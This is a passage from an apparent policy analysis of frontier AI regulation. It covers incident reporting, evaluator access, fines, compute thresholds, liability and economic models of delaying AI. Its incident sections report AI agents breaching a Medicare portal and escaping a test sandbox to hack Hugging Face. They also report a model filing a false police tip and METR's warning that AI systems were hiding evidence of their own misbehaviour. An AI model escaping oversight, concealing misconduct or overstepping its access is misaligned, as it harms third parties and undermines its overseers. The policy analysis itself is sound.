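None of these numbers simply measures broken promises. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security and no published account of it would score zero. That is a fair way to score a promise meant to reassure the public, but it doesn't show that eleven companies leave their weights unprotected. The Stanford researchers changed their indicators between editions, which accounts for some of the fall. One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* covers which of seven methods, from crawling the web to generating data with other models, a developer used to get its training data, and a company can disclose this fully and still be unsafe.

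SaferAI's researchers graded the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies followed them. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every point would score 52 percent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. However, the researchers' standards are borrowed from older industries and may require precise risk estimates that nobody can yet make for AI.

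It is harder for outsiders to check whether a company follows its framework. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its commitments, which Google denied. Outsiders can easily verify when a report was published, but not whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. At Anthropic, that question came up only because METR had access to internal data.

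### When the public hears about incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

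In a smaller case in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic described the incident publicly on October 9, along with other unintended actions by its models. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

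A company can report an incident late because it failed to notice it or because it kept quiet, and the dates alone don't show which. If the reporting deadline starts when the developer finds out, only keeping quiet breaks it. Noticing incidents sooner takes better monitoring, which is harder to require. Monitoring may also get more difficult, since METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

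Companies sometimes report failures that nobody else had noticed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had missed the problem earlier, and as a result raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose. If critics punish honest reports more than silence, companies will have less reason to write them.

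### Employees and outside critics

Employees already have the access that evaluators ask for. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had included similar promises not to criticise it. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

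California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish an employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations, and much of what worries AI researchers does not break any law.

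Several employees have made their concerns public by leaving. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. A resignation attracts attention, but former employees usually still have to keep company secrets, so the public learns that an insider is worried but not exactly why. They also can no longer object to decisions from inside the company.

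In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI requested his private messages about the bill, among other things.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a competitor. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. Encode said he was not funding it. Kwon's explanation justifies questions about money and the lawsuit, but it is a weak justification for demanding messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". A small group has to spend time and money on lawyers to answer a subpoena, whatever it turns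 up, so a subpoena can discourage criticism even when the company has an honest reason for sending it.

### Which reasons for secrecy can secure access meet?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a model that took enormous spending to develop, and can remove its safeguards. Each additional person with access gives attackers another possible way in. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

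Secure access can deal with most of this danger. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever tests they like on a model but can't copy its weights, which stay on the developer's computers. Evaluators can also limit what their own staff know. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers. Some risk remains, but not enough to justify limiting evaluators to black-box tests.

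Dangerous information is a more mixed case. A detailed record of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could also help an attacker, which justifies keeping it from the public but not from specialists, who can read it in a secure room. No arrangement for access will make it safe to release publicly, so the public can get at most a summary from someone it has reason to trust.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators can't forget what they have learned. METR disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. Another evaluator could get an offer from a competitor. Contracts and waiting periods before taking such jobs would help, but they would also shrink the small pool of people able to do the work. Secure access also doesn't settle what an evaluator may publish, as with dangerous information. In *An update on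 independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic openly accepts a compromise in which outsiders see information too sensitive to publish, and then share their evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Secure access does not reduce the burden of overlapping audits, and may add to it. If seven public bodies and evaluators each wanted fifteen interviews, as METR did, a developer would have to arrange 105, many with the same few researchers, and set up protected computers for seven teams. Some of those researchers would otherwise be working on safety. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, complained in 2024 that companies could not jump through hoops in every country. Regulators could address this complaint by accepting one another's results, but first they would have to agree on what a thorough test includes.

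## Why AI rules can fail without any industry influence

AI rules could fail even if companies never lobbied and the regulator had no ties to them. The fines might be too small, or the regulator might lack people who can check what companies report. Models might change faster than the law, or companies might meet every written requirement while their models remained dangerous.

### Fines smaller than the gain

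The economist Gary Becker treated law-breaking as a calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version of the model, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the state catches and punishes the company, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

New York's RAISE Act will cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in roughly eight minutes and $3 million in about 23 minutes.

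Anthropic could easily pay the fine, but whether the fine would deter it depends on G. Suppose a required risk assessment would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise revenue by 1 percent. The delay would cost about $13 million in sales and perhaps $4 million in profit. Even if the state were certain to catch it, the company would gain $3 million by skipping the assessment. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $16 million to deter it.

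The chance of being caught may be even lower. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's turnover in the previous year, so it lags behind when revenue grows quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that pace would put the maximum at about $170 million, while a year at its current pace would put it at about $2 billion.

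Becker's formula leaves out much of what a developer could lose if F is only the fine for one violation. A developer that breaks several duties can face several fines, and an official finding against it may help other people sue. Its reputation is probably worth much more than the fine. Anthropic is worth about $1.76 trillion, so a 0.1 percent fall in its share price after news of a violation would cost shareholders nearly $1.8 billion. But the risk of such a loss deters a company only from violations it expects the public to discover.

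### Too few people who can check

Enforcement depends on people who can tell whether a company's account of its model is true. A state attorney general's office has plenty of lawyers but seldom needs machine-learning engineers. In November 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). Figures for the larger public bodies come from different years, but they show that governments have matched resources with powers unevenly.

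| Body | Staff or money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the model-evaluation unit (July 2026); about 140 planned for the whole office (2024) | Can demand access, impose fines and order a model off the market |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US federal testing centre | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | None over releases; developers cooperate voluntarily |
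| California attorney general | An AI expert and some technologists planned (November 2025) | Can sue for penalties |

Britain therefore has a comparatively well-funded body with no legal powers, while the EU has strong powers but a small team to use them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in Britain's rules that include the lack of a statutory right of access to models and of a power to stop a dangerous model.

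Pay makes it harder for governments to hire AI specialists. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, a high salary for a civil servant. *The Wall Street Journal* reported late that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Some specialists still choose government because they care about the work, despite the much lower pay.

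One small example is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a policy report that advises California on putting SB 53 into practice. Of its 18 authors and advisers, one has since joined the state office that receives developers' reports, another Anthropic, and a third OpenAI.

Politicians can also weaken an agency without industry's help. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the American testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its staff may soften findings they expect the White House to dislike, even if no company has contacted them.

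### Thresholds and definitions that age

The state laws use a compute threshold because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls as developers find better methods. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that this amount had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, developers could match it with an eighth as many, and the new model would fall well below the threshold.

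A developer can also improve a model without a large training run. It can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. It can let a model work longer on each question, which uses more computation but adds nothing to the training total. It can also give the model tools to run programs and check its work. California counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions.

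Analysts expect 200 or more models to pass the threshold by 2030. Many of them may be ordinary by then, so the threshold will also cover models that pose little danger.

California's technology department can recommend new definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally risky. This flexibility helps only if the Commission has staff who can recognise such a model.

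Legislation is slow compared with the technology. California took 23 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 to the start of SB 53's duties in January 2026. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. At that pace, horizons would grow about eightyfold in 23 months, for example from a day's work to about four months' work.

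California's SB 53 took only about a year from introduction to taking effect, but if the trend METR measured continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would still grow tenfold in that time. The trend may not continue, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, so these figures don't measure danger directly. A duty to take "reasonable care" would become outdated more slowly than a numerical threshold, but companies would find it harder to know when they had complied.

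In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, exposing a gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law, seven months after it took effect. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

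The exclusion made sense if legislators pictured a model misbehaving inside a laboratory. Without it, companies might have had to report every successful test, and some might have tested less. In this case, the model escaped the test and harmed another company.

The rule's aging only partly explains this case, because KQED also reports that legislators softened the bill to overcome industry resistance. But by August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The November report that Newsom commissioned also recommends wider incident reporting and safety standards set by the state instead of by each company (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

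Ziosi and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. SB 53 partly avoids the choice by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. That plan has a weakness, because the law did not require a report on the hack, the most important AI incident so far.

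### Compliance on paper

Regulators often measure something that is easy to check instead of the danger itself. Suppose a law required a model to refuse 99 percent of 1,000 dangerous questions on a published list. A developer could pass without lying by training the model to refuse those questions and others worded like them. The regulator would then certify the model, even though someone who asked for the same information in an unusual way might still get it.

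The state laws leave room for the same problem because developers write the safety frameworks they must follow. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only if the model could also act independently over long periods. The company told *Fortune* it was "confident in our compliance".

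If OpenAI is right about its own intentions, it obeyed the law, which would show how much such a law depends on how the company words its promises. The attorney general can enforce a precise promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to write a vaguer one.

The safeguards can also fail even if the developer keeps its promises. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, got detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). All four chatbots come from companies with published frameworks. The findings don't prove that any of the companies broke the law, because SB 53 doesn't require safeguards to succeed and covers only the most catastrophic risks.

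California requires AI companies to submit quarterly summaries of internal risks even if nothing has changed. The Reason Foundation, which favours light regulation, warns that this could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials analyse what they receive. Independent checks would help, but California's new laws on AI auditors set up ways to approve evaluators without requiring any company to hire one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

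### What enforcement there has been

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The European Commission was still asking developers for information and had not announced a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. In April, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from taking enforcement action over alleged violations of its AI law while the court considered xAI's challenge, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

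States have done more with laws that predate modern AI. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ten-count suit brings claims under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Strict liability can make a seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the seller took reasonable care. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, and the Florida Attorney General's Office writes in its complaint that it wants Altman held personally liable. The state alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. Tech Policy Press reported that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, making similar claims.

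Separately, the Hugging Face attack led a coalition of 15 states to demand answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights the community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and misled the public about its controls.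 The company says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI developer had identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has yet decided whether California's allegations are true.

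California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would be $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but could run into billions if it counted one for each customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants the court to order changes to the company's testing. Those changes may matter more than the fine.

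The investigation has already produced information that the reporting rules did not. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. But Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A lawsuit lets the state ask a judge for more information.

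### Would liability work better?

Regulation sets rules for a company to follow before anyone is hurt, while liability gives it a reason to be careful by making it pay for harm afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares them on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

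Liability has an advantage over rules for AI because developers understand their models better than regulators do. It lets developers choose their own precautions instead of following rules that officials may get wrong. It also avoids some of the problems of aging rules, because a court can judge whether a developer took reasonable care given what it knew when it acted. Nobody has to predict in 2025 how a model will escape a test in 2026. Where harm is rare, liability is also cheaper to run, because courts examine only the cases that go wrong, while a regulator has to watch every company all the time.

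The company's limited ability to pay is a strong argument on the other side. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion a year to society. But a company worth $1.76 trillion can't lose more than its own value, so the precaution saves it at most $1.76 billion a year in expected damages. A purely selfish company would skip it even if courts worked perfectly. Compensation would also be of little use to people the catastrophe killed.

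Victims may also be unable to sue successfully. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI later admitted its part, but other victims of cyberattacks may never learn which model the attacker used. SB 53 also gives private citizens no right to sue for violations, according to National Law Review. Even a successful case can take years, and the company may have replaced the model many times by then.

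To make liability work for catastrophic risks, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. The company would then pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money. Weil's proposal might cover Hugging Face's breach, since the agents got into five customer datasets but could have attacked something more vital.

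A court would still need to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been, and experts disagree widely about that. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the breach had cost Hugging Face $2 million, that would usually limit punitive damages to less than $20 million, which is still small for a frontier developer. Weil also suggests compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers have little history to use in pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss.

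Liability therefore suits frequent, traceable harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as bad medical advice or a break-in at another company. The case for rules that apply beforehand is stronger when a disaster could bankrupt the developer. Rules and liability can also support each other. If regulators require incident reports and keep records of what developers knew, a court can more easily judge whether a developer was careless. A successful lawsuit can make a company pay far more than the $1 million that New York can fine it for a first violation.

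## How much delay safety is worth: economic models

Rules that a company must satisfy before releasing an AI model delay the public's access to its benefits. Economists have built several models of when such a delay is worthwhile. These models can't determine how many months to wait, because nobody has measured how much safety a month of delay adds, but they do show which assumptions change the answer.

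### A break-even rule

A delay pays if

Δp × L > B

Here Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and B is the benefit people forgo by waiting.

Suppose a delay means forgoing 2 percent of output for half a year, or 1 percent of a year's output. If a catastrophe would cost 20 years' output, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.01 ÷ 20, or 0.05 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 5 percent to 4.95 percent would break even. If AI is so useful that delay means forgoing 20 percent of output instead of 2 percent, the cut has to be ten times as large.

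A delay fails the test if it doesn't make disaster less likely, however bad the disaster would be. For example, if one company holds back a dangerous model but its rivals release equally dangerous ones on the original date, and the chance of disaster stays the same, Δp is zero.

There are also cases in between. Suppose three equally risky developers could cut the probability by 0.12 percentage points if they all waited half a year. If only one waits, the cut might be 0.04 points, which is too little to justify giving up 1 percent of a year's output. But the public would probably give up less than that, because customers could use the other two companies' products. The company that waited would bear most of the cost.

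### Waiting to find out whether AI is dangerous

A delay gives people time to make AI safer, and it may also let them find out whether AI is dangerous at all. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots even if these prove to harm learning.

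In the model, people become more confident that no disaster is coming with each year that passes without one. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, they put the chance at about 8 percent.

A sector should switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

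The left side is the extra output the sector would gain this year. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. It is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (λ), the chance that the sector can't switch back (η) and everything the sector would lose from then on (the term in brackets). A disaster's damage is δ times the new technology's quality, so better technology does more harm. The two technologies' growth rates are gₙ and gₒ, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

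If the damage in a sector would be three times its output, and Acemoglu and Lensman's other starting values are unchanged, getting stuck with a new technology that improves by 2.6 percent a year costs about 193 times the sector's current annual output. At 3.8 percent a year, it costs about 1,050 times that output. This explains the paper's most surprising result, that when the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

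Those figures depend heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 percent. When a technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the damage it does grows almost as fast as people discount it, so harm in the distant future counts for nearly as much as harm today. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the true parameter values are hugely uncertain.

The case for waiting also weakens if sectors can easily switch back. If all of them could, η and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. If the damage is smaller than the output, a faster-improving technology should spread faster, though still gradually. Faster adoption can also be best if regulation prevents misuse. The model concerns how quickly the economy uses AI, so it offers little guidance on how quickly developers should train stronger models.

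Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a tax that differs by sector. If it can't set such a tax, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

### What if people learn only by using AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans questions this assumption. His 2025 paper, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms from real-world use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, gives misinformation, lost jobs and disruption to education as examples of harms that are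 hard to judge without releasing a product. For harms like these, waiting for proof of safety would postpone the technology's benefits without producing that proof.

Of the recent models, this one comes closest to supporting the view that restrictions on AI are premature. It works best for harms that people can notice and undo. Acemoglu and Lensman also use education as an example, but they doubt that schools could go back after adopting AI. For a harm like an engineered pandemic, learning from experience would be unacceptable.

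The two papers deal with different halves of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Learning about a technology by using it may itself increase that dependence.

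One response is to run small experiments that reveal harms while the damage can still be limited, as Gans (2024) argues in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose something similar in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Regulators would decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must first test it in a restricted trial, or sandbox. After a trial, they would allow the release or withdraw the system. Guerreiro and his co-authors prefer this to a tax on harmful AI because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each one believes.

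Governments can also prepare before they act. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments that wait for clear evidence before building their ability to regulate AI will probably miss the chance for a measured response. Hiring experts and collecting incident reports costs much less than stopping a model, and a government can do both before deciding whether to stop one.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by use and learning by waiting together. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harm, or gain more from success, than the rest of society. The regulator wants the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the company might know and want.

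The best rule in the model is a cap on how much the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The cap restrains a reckless company, while a company that privately learns something alarming can still go slower. In the model, going slower in this way never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had controlled the technology itself. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later.

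This is a strong argument for a speed limit as a type of rule, but it doesn't establish how tight the limit should be, and reassuring evidence could justify raising it quickly. The model has only one company, so it doesn't cover rivals outside the regulator's reach. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which the AI Office's 36 model evaluators might find difficult.

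### How much risk is extra growth worth?

People who agree on the danger might still disagree about how much of it to accept in return for growth. Jones (2023) shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the acceptable amount depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much after consumption doubles, and wellbeing has an upper limit however rich the person becomes.

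In Jones's simpler model, using AI for a year raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. (This δ has nothing to do with the damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's equation.) Society should keep using AI until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, another year of it gains 10 percent of consumption and costs 6 percent (1 percent of 6), so it is worth having. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

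| How fast the value of consumption falls | Years of AI use, at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use, at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

With γ at 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they shouldn't use AI at all, because even one year's use costs 12 percent of consumption. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table is mainly useful for showing that a small disagreement about risk can reverse the decision.

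In a second model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is a world with 2 percent growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. In the most extreme case, AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ ≈ 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
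| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people soon have nearly all the wellbeing that consumption can give them. Longer lives justify much more risk, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy and, in the model, extra years don't lose value as extra consumption does.

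The most serious harm from delay is therefore that the medical benefits would arrive later. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a half-year delay would result in 5 million more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would have to cut the probability of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points to save as many lives on average, counting only people alive today.

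Caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk people should accept. If people barely discount the future and AI doesn't extend life, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ is 2, because extinction destroys more of what they value. If they discount the future just as little but AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. This last result comes from treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people would reject that assumption, and their acceptable risk would be lower.

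Waiting may also be better even when the risk of using AI now is acceptable. If γ is 2 and AI would halve the death rate, a 20 percent chance of extinction is acceptable in Jones's model when the only alternative is never to use AI. But if waiting two years would cut the risk to 10 percent, it could be far better than using AI now or never using it. Jones leaves safety research out of the model, and says it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered further.

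### How much to spend on lowering the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) adds the missing safety research. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might make sense.

The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

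s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1 percent and η is only 0.01, the right side is 1.8 percent, so society should spend a little under 1.8 percent of its income.

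Jones's main estimate is much higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which money can remove, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The ten years of spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This is worthwhile in the model because it saves about one life in 300, and each life is worth over a century of income.

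Nobody knows whether the money would work that well, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Cutting the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of the main estimate is enough to reduce the optimal amount to zero.

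These figures exclude the value of future generations. Including one generation as large as the present population raises the main estimate to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special weight on the distant future, justifies far more government spending on reducing catastrophic risks than there is now.

Delay is another way to trade output for safety. The half-year delay in the break-even example costs 1 percent of a single year's output, far less than 8.1 percent a year for a decade. But delay is good value only if someone uses the time to make AI safer and rivals don't cancel out the gain.

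### Does slowing down help if rivals carry on?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and stronger models. Getting ahead improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. The danger it adds by speeding up threatens all three companies, so each counts only part of the harm it causes.

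Gan assumes that racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing down. In the model, companies under a common rule that best serves their joint interests take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 percent. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance instead, competition still makes the companies go much faster than they would under the common rule.

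At the racing pace, one extra month of development lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Under the break-even rule, a cut of less than 0.01 percentage points is enough to justify losing 2 percent of output for a month, so on these inputs the delay is clearly worthwhile. If only one of the three companies slowed down and the others didn't react, the cut would be about a third as large, or 0.7 points. The delay would still be worthwhile, because in this model each company's AI is a source of danger and slowing any of them helps. But the company that slows down risks losing the prize, and it reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule that binds all three would.

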